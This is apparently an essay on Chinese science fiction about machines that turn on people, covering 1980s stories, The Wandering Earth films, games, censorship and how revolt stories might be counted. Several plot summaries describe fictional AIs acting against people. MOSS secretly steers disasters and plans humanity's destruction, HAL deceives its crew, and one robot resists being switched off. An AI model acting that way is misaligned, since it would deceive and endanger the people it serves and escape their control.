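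In the sequel, "Dream of a Soft Country" (1982), the husband orders Lili to educate herself. She reads the history of feminism, tells him he is a chauvinist boor and demands a divorce of her own. Most of the story takes place in court, where the two argue about her programming largely in the terms of the marriage law, which had recently affirmed the equal status of husband and wife. Lili now disobeys, although her rebellion begins with an order she carries out faithfully. She abandons the task she was built for, but she goes to a judge and does not try to hurt anyone.

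Wei's "A Curious Case" (1981) makes fun of obedience in a different way. Its robot doctor, Fang Fang, treats leukaemia and advanced liver cancer without human help and never needs food, rest or a family. She resembles the selfless model workers of Maoist propaganda. A lawyer in the story points out that if everybody were like her, nobody would have a family or children and humanity would soon die out. Fang Fang is an obedient servant, and the joke about extinction targets people who might be told to imitate her.

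Wei's two stories about Lili, the robot wife, raised moral questions about robots, consistent with Wu Yan's account, but their moral questions were mainly about husbands and officials. Critics recognized this, took the stories as an attack on Chinese society, and singled them out in a backlash against science fiction in 1982. The campaign against "spiritual pollution" ended the boom the following year. In September 1984 the American magazine *Amazing* published an English version that combined the two stories.

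### The official and his double

The clearest Chinese story of a machine revolt from the 1980s is Huang Jianxin's film *Dislocation*, which was shot for a Xi'an studio in 1986 and released in 1987. Mainland science fiction films were rare. SF Encyclopedia mentions two from earlier in the decade, and MIFF's festival programme note calls *Dislocation* China's first science fiction comedy.

Its hero, Zhao Shuxin, is an engineer who has had no time for research since he was promoted to head a large department. He has nightmares in which microphones surround him, files nearly bury him, and medical staff in black uniforms try to kill him. Looking in a mirror gives him the idea of building a robot that looks like him to attend his meetings.

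The robot enjoys them. A summary by the film scholar Cui, reproduced in xirdalium's *dislocation* (2012), describes it learning to drink and smoke and growing fond of giving speeches. The Bedlam Files' *Dislocation* adds that it smokes to look authoritative. It asks Zhao why humans make so many rules and then expect others to obey them. Zhao warns it that thinking too much is dangerous. The robot goes out with his girlfriend and offers her the key to his house. It also steals and threatens people with violence. When Zhao proposes giving it work too dangerous for humans, it openly defies him. He destroys it after a final struggle for power, then looks in the mirror again, and his nightmares return.

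In *Dislocation*, the robot begins as an obedient servant, then disobeys, and finally revolts. It revolts only against Zhao, and it seems to want his position and pleasures more than his death. The film is a machine-revolt story, the kind China supposedly lacks, but it is not a robot-apocalypse story because human rule is never in danger.

Huang's film can be read as a satire of bureaucracy, but it is still a robot-revolt story. Isaacson calls the double "a very socialist robot" because its work consists of the meetings and banquets of Chinese official life. In Lancaster University's *Robots on Film*, Lingxia Zhou says that the robot learns from the people around it and that bureaucratic power soon corrupts it. She compares it to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to be abusive. Western revolt stories have social targets too. At the 2020 seminar, the Chinese writer Xia Jia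 discussed the robots of *R.U.R.* as a comment on how capitalism treats workers, and people still count that play as a robot uprising.

### Rebels in the network and a robot child

Liu Cixin, who later wrote the Three-Body trilogy, finished the novel *China 2185* in 1989. It opens with a young engineer scanning the preserved brain of Mao Zedong. Mao and five other dead people come back as software, and an uprising inside the country's computer network paralyses the government, which has to shut the network down to end it. The scale of the conflict puts the novel in the last row, "takeover or extinction". It is less clear whether this counts as a *machine* revolt, because the rebels began as copies of human minds, but if Frankenstein's creature counts, they probably should too. Liu never formally published the book, which circulated online years later, so it shows what a Chinese engineer in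 his twenties could imagine in 1989 but very little about what the public was reading.

Wang Jinkang began publishing in the 1990s and reached a much larger audience. By 2013, Wu Yan counted him among the country's leading science fiction writers. In "The Song of Life" (1995), a scientist believes that the instinct to survive is encoded in DNA and that he can translate it into music. He gives this instinct to a robot child that lives with his family, then fears that machines with a will to live would compete with humanity and displace it.

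The central danger in Wang's story is takeover, though no war takes place. The robot wants to go on existing, a motive that Chinese robots had mostly lacked. Kaman and Iron Egg have nothing to gain from disobeying, Lili objects to her marriage only after a course of reading, and Zhao's double picks up its appetites from officials. Wang's robot has its own reason to resist anyone who might switch it off, as HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and its creator is as frightened of it as any of his Western counterparts are of theirs. The worry that Wu Yan assigns to later generations had therefore appeared in a mainland magazine story by the mid-1990s.

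### Revolts without much of a tradition

*Dislocation* disproves the strong claim if it means that no Chinese author or director told a story about a machine revolt. The claim is usually about a tradition, though, and there the evidence is more mixed. The works from this half-century look more like the beginnings of a tradition than an established one. Few revolts or feared takeovers are known from the period. One was in a satirical comedy that Domino Theory calls a cult classic, and another was in a work that stayed out of print. None of their machines seems to have become a common reference, as Skynet did in English. Political campaigns also interrupted the genre in 1966 and 1983, which made it harder for writers to build on each other's work. However, Wu Yan believes that recent fiction owes much to the early reform years, so the break after 1983 may have been less complete than the earlier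 ones.

The claim that robot-apocalypse stories are rare in China holds up better than the claim that there are none. Obedient servants dominate the fiction of the 1950s and 1960s, and the most widely read robot character of the boom years was a household servant. Robots that caused trouble in Chinese stories before 1986 usually did so by following instructions or asking for a divorce. The list is incomplete, since Kunze notes that most of the stories in the regional magazines remain largely unexplored. These could easily include one or two rebel robots.

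Any comparison of the number of robot-revolt stories in China and the United States must also account for how much science fiction each country produced. China produced far less in these decades, so it would have had fewer revolt stories even if its writers had liked the theme just as much. It would be more useful to compare the share of each country's robot stories that end in revolt.

Even a low Chinese share would be hard to interpret, because for much of the period writers worked under a rule that fiction should teach correct science and a doctrine that machines could not think. Readers who met only helpful robots in those years were seeing what editors could safely print. Those limits could change quickly, as the "Siema" affair shows. Within a decade of the rules loosening, stories appeared in which robots destroyed a man's life's work, sued for divorce and tried to take over their maker's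 life.

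## Machines that turn on people in Chinese fiction, film and games since 2000

The most widely seen Chinese story about a machine turning on people is *The Wandering Earth* (2019), one of the biggest hits in the history of Chinese cinema. Frant Gwo directed the film, which takes its premise from a story by Liu Cixin. The Sun is about to swallow the Earth, so a world government builds 10,000 engines to push the planet to another star, a journey of 2,500 years. As the Earth passes Jupiter, a surge in Jupiter's gravity knocks out many of the engines, and the two planets start to move closer together.

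### MOSS

A computer called MOSS runs the space station that flies ahead of the Earth. MOSS calculates that the planet is lost, decides to leave with the station as an ark that can seed a new world with life, and puts the crew into hibernation. A Chinese astronaut, Liu Peiqiang, breaks out and works with a Russian colleague to stop the departure, but the station's automatic defences kill the colleague. Liu disables MOSS by starting a fire, then sacrifices himself by flying the station into a jet of plasma. The explosion throws the Earth clear of Jupiter.

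This version of MOSS is hard to place on the scale of five plot types. When Liu accuses it of deserting, it answers that it is faithfully carrying out the government's orders, and the government has approved the ark as a fallback. Judged by the first film alone, MOSS is a case of harmful obedience, like the computer in *WarGames*, though it is much more willing to let people die. At the Berggruen Institute's 2020 seminar, the writer Fei Dao took it that way, describing a machine that reaches a rational conclusion the heroes cannot accept because their values are different. He compared people and AI to parents and children, since an AI learns its principles from the data people give it, and wondered what a machine would learn about humans from this film.

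The prequel, *The Wandering Earth 2* (2023), removes most of the doubt. It is set while the engines are being built, and "550 series" computers do much of the building. Tu Hengyu, a computer scientist, has a two-minute recording of his dead daughter's mind. When he uploads it to the newest model, the 550W, engines on the Moon explode and send the Moon falling towards the Earth. Three hundred older astronauts volunteer to stay on the Moon and break it up by setting off the world's nuclear weapons by hand. Tu drowns in a flooded data centre, but a digital copy of him restarts the network in time to fire the Earth's engines.

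Partway through the credits, the 550W speaks to Tu's copy. It now calls itself MOSS, which is "550W" turned upside down. It reveals that it was involved in all the major crises, including some that have not happened yet, and that it has decided the best way to preserve human civilization is to destroy humanity. That puts MOSS in the last row of the scale, takeover or extinction. The revelation also makes the near-collision with Jupiter in the first film part of a plan.

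MOSS's plan can be interpreted in different ways. *The Ignition of Species Being*, a Marxist essay on the second film in Bright Lights Film Journal, suggests that MOSS has learned to control people by distracting them. In this reading, humans might destroy one another if left alone, so MOSS supplies one outside emergency after another to make them cooperate. The essay argues that only MOSS could know enough to have written the captions that announce each disaster years ahead. It also raises the possibility that the dying Sun is a hoax. In an early scene, a trainee asks his instructor whether the solar crisis is real, and the instructor replies that it must be, or there would be nothing to fight for.

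The credits scene supports the idea that MOSS engineered the crises. The idea of a false solar crisis depends on much weaker hints, and it would be odd for a computer that stages disasters to keep people alive to also intend to wipe them out. The essay is stronger on how MOSS gained so much power. In the film, automation replaces industrial workers on a huge scale, and the 550 series builds 5,321 engines in 14 years. The Chinese ambassador sighs that people will sooner or later be replaced, but nobody seriously tries to stop it.

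Tens of millions of people have seen these films. The first took 4.687 billion yuan (about $694 million) at the box office and the second 4.043 billion, according to Jiang (2026) in *‘Wandering Earth 3’ script keeps being revised amid China’s rapid tech progress*. At 45 to 50 yuan a ticket, roughly the New Year holiday price, that is about 100 million tickets for the first film and 80 million for the second. Global Times reports that the second drew more than 20 million viewers in its first three days.

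Part one of a third film is due on 6 February 2027, the first day of the Chinese New Year, and a second part should follow in 2028. By early December 2026, more than 400,000 users of one ticketing app had marked the film as one they wanted to see, according to *《流浪地球3》想看人数突破40万* (2026), a report by the Jiangxi television news programme 都市现场. The official synopsis says that the long voyage is full of dangers and that a younger generation must step forward, but it does not mention MOSS.

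A better clue comes from the script adviser, Wang Hongwei, who says in 中国电影报道's *流浪地球3全程跟进AI技术发展* (2026), a short item from a Chinese film news programme, that the crew followed developments in AI throughout and wanted to convey serious thinking about its future. In August, after two and a half years, Gwo was still revising the script because, he said, Chinese technology was advancing too fast. 生活帮's *郭帆称流浪地球3还没剪完* (2026) reports him saying in late November that filming was not completely finished and that he was mainly editing. Whether MOSS's plan leads to open war with humanity won't be known until the film is released.

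### MOSS beside Skynet and HAL

RogerEbert.com's review of *The Wandering Earth II* (2023) likens MOSS to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Gwo listed that film, *Terminator 2* and *Interstellar* as his favourite science fiction films in China Film Insider's *CFI Interview*.

| | HAL | Skynet | MOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Protect the mission and avoid being switched off | Remove humans as a threat to itself | Preserve human civilization, at first by leaving Earth behind and later by destroying humanity |
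| Method | Lies to the crew, cuts off life support and locks an astronaut outside | Starts a nuclear war, then hunts the survivors with machines | Puts the crew to sleep; secretly steers disasters that people take for accidents or human crimes |
| Outcome | The last astronaut shuts it down | Human fighters are winning, so it sends killers into the past | Liu burns it and Earth escapes Jupiter, but the larger plan is unresolved |

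In *The Wandering Earth*, MOSS is close to a copy of HAL. It has a red eye and controls a spacecraft with a sleeping crew, and an astronaut has to get past its defences to disable it. By the end of *The Wandering Earth 2*, it threatens as many people as Skynet does. But while Skynet's enemies know they are at war with a machine, the people in this film keep trusting the computer that is organizing the rescue as they fight terrorists, a falling moon and a deadline.

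MOSS's motive also has an American precedent. In the film *I, Robot* (2004), a computer called VIKI seizes power because it has concluded that humans need protection from themselves. MOSS goes further by seeking to preserve human civilization without the people. Both computers act without hatred, believing that they are fulfilling their purpose.

The film-makers added the computer MOSS, which does not appear in Liu Cixin's original story. Beijing Review reports that Liu has said the plot of the second film has little to do with what he wrote. MOSS is therefore some evidence of what the makers of a state-backed commercial film expected a holiday audience to enjoy, but no evidence of what Liu thinks about AI.

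The drama in the films, though, is mostly about getting engines to work, not about MOSS. Gwo told China Film Insider that Chinese people are less familiar with robots because China did not industrialize as Western countries did. He built the first film around a father and son to make its cold world easier for Chinese audiences to accept. A 都市现场 list of what viewers remember from the series includes the planetary engines, the underground cities and the space elevator, but not MOSS. That is only one news item, but it fits the graded claim.

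It also helps explain how Selina Xu could use screen adaptations of Liu's fiction to contrast Chinese optimism with American dread. Someone who watches *The Wandering Earth* for its engineering sees humanity united behind a vast public project. The same film includes a machine revolt, but viewers can easily treat it as a subplot, especially because the most important revelation comes during the credits.

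Viewers can find encouragement even in the villain. Yi Zeng, who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Global Times that MOSS showed what an AI could do if it lacked emotions and did not understand human beings. Tu and his digital daughter, however, kept their love for each other and helped to save the Earth. Zeng said the film had strengthened his wish to build friendly AIs with emotions. The supercomputer maker Sugon was happy for its new cooling equipment to appear as part of the 550W, which suggests that it did not expect the computer's plans to make viewers think less of the equipment.

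### Destroyers in print and in games

Printed fiction offers a wider range of threatening machines. In 2020 New Star Press published *Artificial Gods*, an anthology of 14 stories about AI by 12 Chinese writers. According to Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future*, all of them deal with relations between humans and AI and with worries about the future. AI is a powerful destroyer in some and an innocent creature in others. The chief editor, Liu Weijia, said that many people had thought fear of AI groundless until 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat famous masters of the board game Go.

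One of the 14 is Jiang Bo's "Gate of the Machines", which had won a Galaxy Award, a leading Chinese prize for science fiction. Zhang, in Beijing Review, dates *The Gate of Machines* to around 2023, but the title is at least three years older, since it was already in the anthology. She describes a dark future in which humans and machines merge until the line between them blurs. The five-part scale has no category for such a story, which can be frightening without a revolt because people gradually stop being human.

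Han Song, known for his bleak visions of modern China, presents a similar difficulty in his 2000 novel *Red Star Over America*. Nummi (2022) summarizes the plot in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*. In 2066 the United States is in its second civil war, and China is the leading power thanks to Amando, an AI that decides the course of everyone's life in advance and tries to make them all as happy as possible. Then aliens arrive, and Amando is useless against them. Amando is in charge without having rebelled, because people willingly handed over their lives to it, so a researcher who counted only uprisings would miss the novel.

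Commercial games are less subtle. In *Punishing: Gray Raven*, a 2019 game from the Chinese studio Kuro Games, a virus spreads through the world's machines and turns them against people. The machines overrun the Earth, and the surviving humans retreat to a space station. The player leads soldiers with human minds and mechanical bodies in a campaign to retake the planet. *Girls' Frontline*, a Chinese game from 2016, has a more straightforward revolt in which a company's military androids slaughter its human staff. The player commands friendly androids against them.

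*Punishing: Gray Raven* has the outcome of a robot-apocalypse story, but it is less clear whether the cause fits. An infected machine may have no purpose of its own and be no more responsible for its actions than a rabid dog. The game does include deliberate revolt, however, because characters called Ascendants, who can control infected machines, have chosen to side against humanity. Players of both games spend many hours getting fond of artificial comrades while shooting artificial enemies, so it is difficult to say what attitude to AI they would take away.

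Wu Yan, the historian of Chinese science fiction, told the Berggruen Institute's seminar that AI stories have grown in number and variety since 1984, and that today's often involve competition between humans and "post-human species". Virginia Conn's view is that robot uprisings are rarer in Chinese work. Both are specialists' impressions, and both can be right, since a theme can be common in China and even more common in the United States.

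### Carers, companions and systems

Many of the best-known recent Chinese stories are about quieter subjects than machines turning on people. In Xia Jia's "Tongtong's Summer" (2014), a girl's injured grandfather moves in with her family, and her father brings home a robot called Ah Fu to look after him. The girl discovers that a young man operates Ah Fu remotely and that the robot, which copies his movements, has no intelligence of its own. The grandfather then learns to operate one, and old people who can hardly leave their homes begin using the machines to visit and care for each other.

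Ah Fu is an obedient servant, but a person controls its every movement. The story is hopeful about technology, though that hope depends on what old people can still contribute. It is little evidence of what Xia expects from a machine with a mind.

Xia's *The AI Story Is Not Done*, part essay and part fiction, follows a writer with an overdue deadline who looks back on two successful AI stories. In one, the mathematician Alan Turing spends his last years confiding in a conversation program called Christopher, which he has taught to say "I love you too". In the other, unhappy people turn to a virtual therapist. The danger in both stories is loneliness, which the machine may relieve or only appear to relieve.

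The writer cannot produce another. In the third year of the coronavirus pandemic, she is queueing for a test in a Chinese city. She recalls asking the speaker at an online talk on AI and epidemic control how his models would keep real people one metre apart in a line. He had no answer. She thinks a perfectly reliable system would need perfectly reliable human parts, perhaps with chips inside them. Escape from such a world is an old plot, but it is not clear in any of the famous versions where people should escape to. At the end, people are still waiting in queues and shelters, with "no gods, no saviors, no super AI".

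This is a dark piece of writing about automation, and none of its machines has desires. It would count as evidence that China lacks revolt stories, but hardly as evidence that Chinese writers are relaxed about technology.

Chen Qiufan, who used to work in the technology industry, often writes about people harmed by technological progress. His novel *Waste Tide* (2013) is about migrant workers who sort the world's electronic waste on a polluted Chinese island. A virus gives one of them, a young woman named Mimi, a second and far more powerful mind, and the workers rise against the clans that exploit them. Although the story includes an inhuman intelligence, the grievance behind the rebellion belongs to human labourers. It resembles the grievance in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, where the exploited workers are artificial.

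The critic Sanfeng told the Berggruen Institute's seminar that writers should concentrate on the emotional and ethical conflicts that AI is already causing. His examples were Chen's *The Algorithms for Life* and stories by Xia Jia, Baoshu and Hao Jingfang, all of which he thought were influenced by the British television series *Black Mirror*. He also praised a Japanese book in which humans and AI live together happily, and hoped that science fiction could soothe a fearful public. His belief that the public is fearful is at least weak evidence against the idea that Chinese culture has no fear of AI.

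The gentlest robot of recent years is probably LW31, the hero of *Living With Robots*, which won China's Nebula Award (not the American prize) in 2023. Zhang calls LW31 warm, clumsy and "utterly unthreatening". "Gate of the Machines" also won a prize, so the awards do not consistently favor gentle robots.

### Hao Jingfang's machines and Asimov's

In *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other*, a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, Xiuqi Huang (2024) compares collections by two leading authors, Hao Jingfang's AI stories in *Humanity's Other Shore* (2017) and Isaac Asimov's robot stories in *The Complete Robot* (1982). Huang finds something close to the reverse of the idea that Chinese culture sees robots as companions and Western culture sees them as rebels.

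Asimov and Hao both make AI a double of humanity, like people in some ways and completely alien in others, but they disagree about where it is heading. Asimov's robots become more human as they develop, and some come to classify themselves as human. Their origins tie them to people and make them sympathetic, which fits his view that the "Frankenstein complex" has no rational basis. Hao's AIs have no bodies or emotions and commit themselves to aims that are not human. In one of her stories, astronauts return to Earth to find that a computer called Zeus guides the population through chips in their brains.

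Huang relates Hao's approach to the rapid progress of real AI. By giving machines intelligence but no feelings, Hao leaves humans with something no machine can replace. In the thesis, Huang criticizes this approach because it reduces human nature to emotion and defines AI by the lack of it. Asimov could portray robots more kindly because he wrote most of his robot stories when no machine could hold a conversation or compete for a job.

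So the date of a story may matter more than its author's country. Asimov is also a poor representative of American fiction because he set out to write against the robot-rebellion plot. Comparing Hao with *The Terminator* would have given a very different result. Huang's study rules out the idea that all Chinese writers imagine friendly machines and all Americans imagine hostile ones, but it cannot show which attitude is more common in either country.

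### The dispute over "Chineseness"

Anyone who speaks of a Chinese tradition of gentle robots assumes that Chinese science fiction has a character of its own. Chinese writers disagree about whether it does. At the Berggruen Institute's seminar, Xia Jia denied that there was any essential "Chineseness". She argued that differences from the West come from China's particular experience of modernization. Baoshu accepted the word as a description but not as a rule for writers. He thought a grand sense of history and ideas such as family lineage, filial piety and the Way of Heaven tended to appear in Chinese work without anyone forcing them.

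Chen Qiufan admitted that his generation had begun by imitating Western authors and that most of their stories still belonged to a Western tradition, with a few Chinese elements. He found the deliberate use of Chinese symbols laboured and was more interested in whether writers could imagine a truly Chinese order of science and technology. Hao Jingfang, who chaired the discussion, thought national character would emerge on its own if writers stayed true to their own experience.

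Huang is harsher about "Chinese-style SF", a label that has circulated in the American magazine *Clarkesworld* and on the Chinese platform *Non-Exist*. Its supporters distinguish Chinese stories by adding elements of traditional culture. Huang thinks this accepts Western science fiction as the norm and makes China exotic by comparison, and that it treats Chinese culture as a timeless essence, cut off from how Chinese people live.

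It can be hard to say what makes a story distinctively Chinese. Gwo described the father-son relationship at the centre of *The Wandering Earth* as having intrinsically Chinese characteristics, but *Terminator 2*, one of his favourite films, is about a boy who finds a substitute father in a robot, and *Interstellar* is about a father who leaves his daughter to save humanity. A Chinese father may well talk to his son differently, but family plots about technological disasters are not unique to Chinese films.

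If Xia is right, a shortage of robot revolts in Chinese fiction would need a historical explanation, such as what publishers allowed or which foreign works were available, and not just an appeal to Chinese tradition. Baoshu's position leaves more room for culture, since filial piety might draw writers towards stories about robots that care for the old. But in *The Wandering Earth 2*, a father's devotion to his child sets off the disaster.

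### Why a list of examples cannot settle the graded claim

MOSS and the games are enough to refute the strong claim, since they meet most of the tests for a tradition. There are several such works, one reached an enormous audience, and people use it as a common reference. In February 2023, a month after the second film opened, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released a chatbot called MOSS. The case is weakest on continuity, because Gwo named American films as his models, not *Dislocation* or the stories of Wang Jinkang.

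The graded claim is about proportions, so a list of examples can't test it without a count of all the stories about intelligent machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China published 400 such stories in some period and 40 were about revolts, while the United States published 1,000 and 300 were about revolts. A critic could list all 40 Chinese examples, but the revolt share would still be 10 percent in China and 30 percent in the United States. A list of friendly Chinese robots can't establish the claim either, for the same reason.

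Existing comparisons do not provide the missing figures. Huang reads one AI collection from each side. Nummi analyses two stories, Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy" and Fei Dao's "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales", both in Ken Liu's English translations. Close reading helps explain how a story works, but two hand-picked stories cannot show what is typical. Readers who rely on translations are also limited to the stories that translators and foreign editors considered worth translating.

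A fair count would start by selecting works the same way in both countries. For short fiction, researchers could read every issue of a leading magazine from each country over the same years and include each story in which an artificial mind affects the plot. This is slow, but a keyword search would miss a character like Amando. Films and games need their own samples, such as the 50 highest-earning science fiction titles in each country each decade. The foreign films that Chinese people watch should be a separate category, because they are evidence of what audiences know, not of what Chinese authors wrote.

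The sample also has to be large. If 30 percent of American AI stories and 20 percent of Chinese ones were revolts, researchers would need about 290 stories from each country to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the shares were 25 and 20 percent, they would need about 1,100 from each. *Artificial Gods* has 14 stories. Even if half of them contained a revolt, the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The anthology is also not a random sample, because its theme is worries over AI.

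At least two people should then classify the plots. They should read every story independently and use the five-part scale to record the most serious thing a machine does. They should note separately whether the machine acts for its own purposes, whether the conflict is the main plot or a subplot, and how the story ends. Working from summaries with the names and places changed would reduce the influence of their expectations about each country.

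Simple agreement between readers can mislead, because two people who label nearly everything "obedient servant" will agree most of the time by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of stories on which the readers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85 percent and would agree on 60 percent by chance, kappa is 0.25 divided by 0.40, or about 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The first *Wandering Earth* would be a good test, since one reader might call MOSS's departure a revolt and another might call it obedience. Researchers should run the comparison once with such borderline works counted as revolts and once without, to see whether the answer changes.

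They would also have to decide how much each work counts. If every title counted equally, *The Wandering Earth 2* would count the same as a magazine story that a few thousand people read. Weighting by audience would make the two films dominate the Chinese sample, and China could look as preoccupied with computers that kill as Hollywood.

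## Foreign films, censorship and sponsorship in Chinese science fiction

For about a century, with long interruptions, foreign studios and publishers have supplied Chinese audiences with stories about machines that turn on people. A count of Chinese works would therefore understate how familiar these audiences are with such stories. It might also be a poor guide to what Chinese authors would write if left alone, because officials, publishers and sponsors all influence which stories appear.

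### Foreign machines on Chinese screens

European and American films dominated Chinese cinemas until the early 1950s. Wang (2021), in *Sci-Fi Film Studies in Mainland China*, reports that Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* and James Whale's *Frankenstein* were well received in China in the 1920s and 1930s. In *Metropolis*, a robot double of a young woman incites workers to wreck the machines their city depends on. Whale's film reached China decades before the novel was available in Chinese.

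The new Communist government then removed Hollywood films, and studios in Shanghai and Changchun dubbed Soviet and Czechoslovak science fiction instead. The titles Wang lists are about spaceflight, prehistoric animals and the inventions of Jules Verne. For about 25 years, most filmgoers would have had little chance to see a machine revolt on screen. American science fiction returned after the Cultural Revolution, at first mainly in print. Film magazines introduced readers to *Star Wars* and *Futureworld*, which is set in a robot theme park. In 1992 Shen Dong wrote the first Chinese master's thesis on science fiction film, which sorted the genre's plots into four patterns, including "robot/Frankenstein".

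*Terminator Genisys*, in which Skynet spreads disguised as a popular new operating system, opened in China on Sunday 23 August 2015 and earned $26.97 million that day (The Numbers, *International Box Office*, 2015). After about a week it had earned $82.8 million there, almost as much as the $89.5 million it had earned in North America (Collinson, *Terminator Genisys crosses $400 million worldwide*, 2015). The Chinese earnings represent about 15 million tickets at the average price of the time, roughly 35 yuan. They were also nearly a fifth of the film's final worldwide total of $432 million (The Numbers, *Terminator: Genisys*).

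Some of that success was due to timing. *Box Office*, a report on ComicBook.com, points out that China had held back Hollywood films since late June to protect local films from competition, so audiences may have been eager to see any American blockbuster. But *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, whose villain is an artificial intelligence that tries to exterminate humanity, had an even bigger opening day in China, at $33.9 million. Ticket sales don't show whether the films made viewers more worried about AI, but by 2015 millions of Chinese people had paid to see a robot apocalypse. Unfamiliarity with the plot is therefore a weak explanation for their optimism.

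The authorities also admitted these films while objecting to others. Film Stories' *The rise and fall of Hollywood movies in China* gives examples of what causes trouble. *Skyfall* lost a scene in which a security guard dies in Shanghai, and the makers of the 2012 *Red Dawn* turned its Chinese invaders into North Koreans. Both changes protected China's image. Skynet did not threaten that image because it is an American computer that destroys American cities.

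### What Chinese writers took from abroad

News of Čapek's *R.U.R.* reached Chinese magazines in the 1920s, but most modern American science fiction arrived much later. Song and colleagues describe a burst of translation between 1978 and 1983 that brought in Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke, Ray Bradbury and Robert Heinlein. Translation then fell sharply, and the genre did not recover until the mid-1990s.

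Foreign science fiction also reached China through unofficial channels. The novelist Chen Qiufan grew up in the 1980s and 1990s in Shantou, a coastal city with easy access to entertainment from Hong Kong. *Sci-Fi Writer or Prophet*, a Wired profile by Yi-Ling Liu (2021), reports that his father, an engineer, brought home Asimov and Clarke, and that Chen bought bootleg DVDs of *Blade Runner* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In both films artificial minds kill people. Chen's first story, written in high school, is about aliens who give humanity a marvellous technology and then use it to enslave them. A study of Chinese audiences based only on official releases would miss much of what he watched.

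Foreign influence does not always lead writers to stories about robot revolt. Wei Yahua's comedy about the robot wife disputes Asimov's laws, and the trouble in it comes from obedience. The television series *Black Mirror* may have had a similar effect. The critic Sanfeng told the Berggruen Institute's seminar that its influence on recent Chinese AI fiction was hard to exaggerate. Most episodes show people suffering because a device works as its makers intended. Chinese writers who learned from the series would be more likely to write about harmful obedience than about an uprising.

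Chinese authors have therefore had foreign models for every kind of plot on the scale. If they write fewer stories about robot revolts than Americans do, it is not because they don't know the theme, at least for the generation now in mid-career.

### The campaign of 1983

The most damaging official attack on Chinese science fiction since the Cultural Revolution was the campaign against "spiritual pollution", a Party term for harmful ideas, many of them from the West. It followed a speech by Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, at a Party meeting on 11 and 12 October 1983. The campaign peaked in mid-November and faded the following spring. In *Spiritual Pollution Thirty Years On*, Barmé (2013) argues that it mattered more than its length suggests because it was part of a longer struggle against "bourgeois liberalisation" that had begun in 1979.

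Kunze has collected the charges that major newspapers made against science fiction that November. *Guangming Daily* reported that, at a meeting, the national association of popular science writers had complained of pseudo-science, superstition, hedonism, eroticism and discontent with the Party. *People's Daily* objected that some authors discussed social and political problems instead of conveying correct knowledge, and it also objected to plots in which criminals and unscrupulous scientists abused technology. The Shanghai paper *Wenhui Daily* added charges of horror and the pursuit of profit.

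A robot-apocalypse story would have been open to several of these charges, although none of them was about robots that rebel. Such stories are frightening and usually feature a reckless scientist, and in 1983 nobody could have called them correct knowledge.

In *Sci-fi with Socialist Characteristics* (2014), the journalist James Palmer describes how the campaign affected individual writers. He reports that Zheng Wenguang had a heart attack early in 1983 and still had to face a "struggle session", a meeting where people publicly denounce someone. Officials also began checking stories for scientific accuracy. When Ye Yonglie, the creator of the robot Iron Egg, wrote a story in which heroic Chinese scientists eradicate AIDS, the Ministry of Health objected that China had no AIDS cases, "thus proving that socialism is superior", and that the story would cause confusion and chaos.

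Ye's story was patriotic and had a happy ending, but it still got into trouble because it implied that China had the problem at all. An author who imagined Chinese machines killing Chinese people had good reason to expect a similar response. Accuracy can't have been the only concern. Palmer notes that during the same decade mainstream newspapers uncritically reported telepathy and miraculous healing by masters of *qigong*, a traditional breathing and movement practice.

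Many writers stopped writing or left the field, and Song and colleagues write that publication slowed almost to a standstill. The campaign therefore reduced the number of Chinese science fiction stories on all subjects, including robots, but its effect on the share of robot stories that end in revolt is less clear. *Dislocation*, one of the few mainland science fiction films of the following years, was about a robot that rebels. A state studio made it less than three years after the campaign ended.

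### Approval before publication

Today's controls are less dramatic, but they apply to every book. Virginia Conn told Domino Theory that literature in China needs official approval before publication. Most of the filtering probably happens earlier, when authors and editors guess what officials will accept. Chen Qiufan told Yi-Ling Liu that he had wanted to write about California becoming independent, but his publishers advised against it because they doubted it would get past the censors.

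When an author drops a story at this stage, there is no rejected manuscript for scholars to count, so nobody can say how many of the dropped stories were about machines.

Authors also learn to write fiction that officials can read as harmless. Liu observes that Chen's *Waste Tide* can be read as an attack on the Chinese government's environmental failures, on American hypocrisy or on consumerism everywhere. Chen told her that when he speaks to officials, he presents science fiction as a way to encourage innovation and fills his message with "positive energy", a stock official phrase. His fiction is much less cheerful, so a researcher who relied on such speeches would misjudge it.

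### The film guidance of 2020

Officials now promote the genre as well as police it. On 7 August 2020 the China Film Administration and the China Association for Science and Technology, which represents scientists, jointly issued ten measures to support science fiction films. The Film Administration belongs to the Party's Central Publicity Department, according to RADII's *Chinese Film Authorities Put Sci-Fi at Heart of "Movie Superpower" Plan*.

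Xinhua's *China to further promote development of sci-fi films* (2020) lists much of the practical help, including favourable tax and finance policies, better special effects, university training, and scripts adapted from novels, comics and games. The film critic Zhang Wei (2020), in *Guangming Daily*, also mentions a pool of science advisers for film-makers and a plan to recommend suitable films to schools. In return, film-makers should follow Xi Jinping's political thought, highlight Chinese values, spread scientific ideas and celebrate the spirit of scientists.

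Neither these accounts nor RADII's mentions a rule against hostile machines. The request to celebrate scientists could still discourage stories about them, because the scientist is usually to blame in *Frankenstein* and the stories it inspired. In a film that honours scientists, the danger is more likely to come from nature, as when the Sun threatens the Earth.

Chinese science fiction is still partly meant to popularize science. In *On the Development of China's Science Fiction Films*, Zou and Chen (2022), who both work at the state's research institute for science popularization, consider the genre as a means of raising scientific literacy. But officials now want more from it. A draft plan from the Beijing city government says the science fiction industry will help develop new productive forces and make China a scientific power. 科普时报 (2026), a popular science newspaper, reports that the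 industry's output first exceeded 100 billion yuan in 2023, when it reached 113.29 billion, and has grown steadily since.

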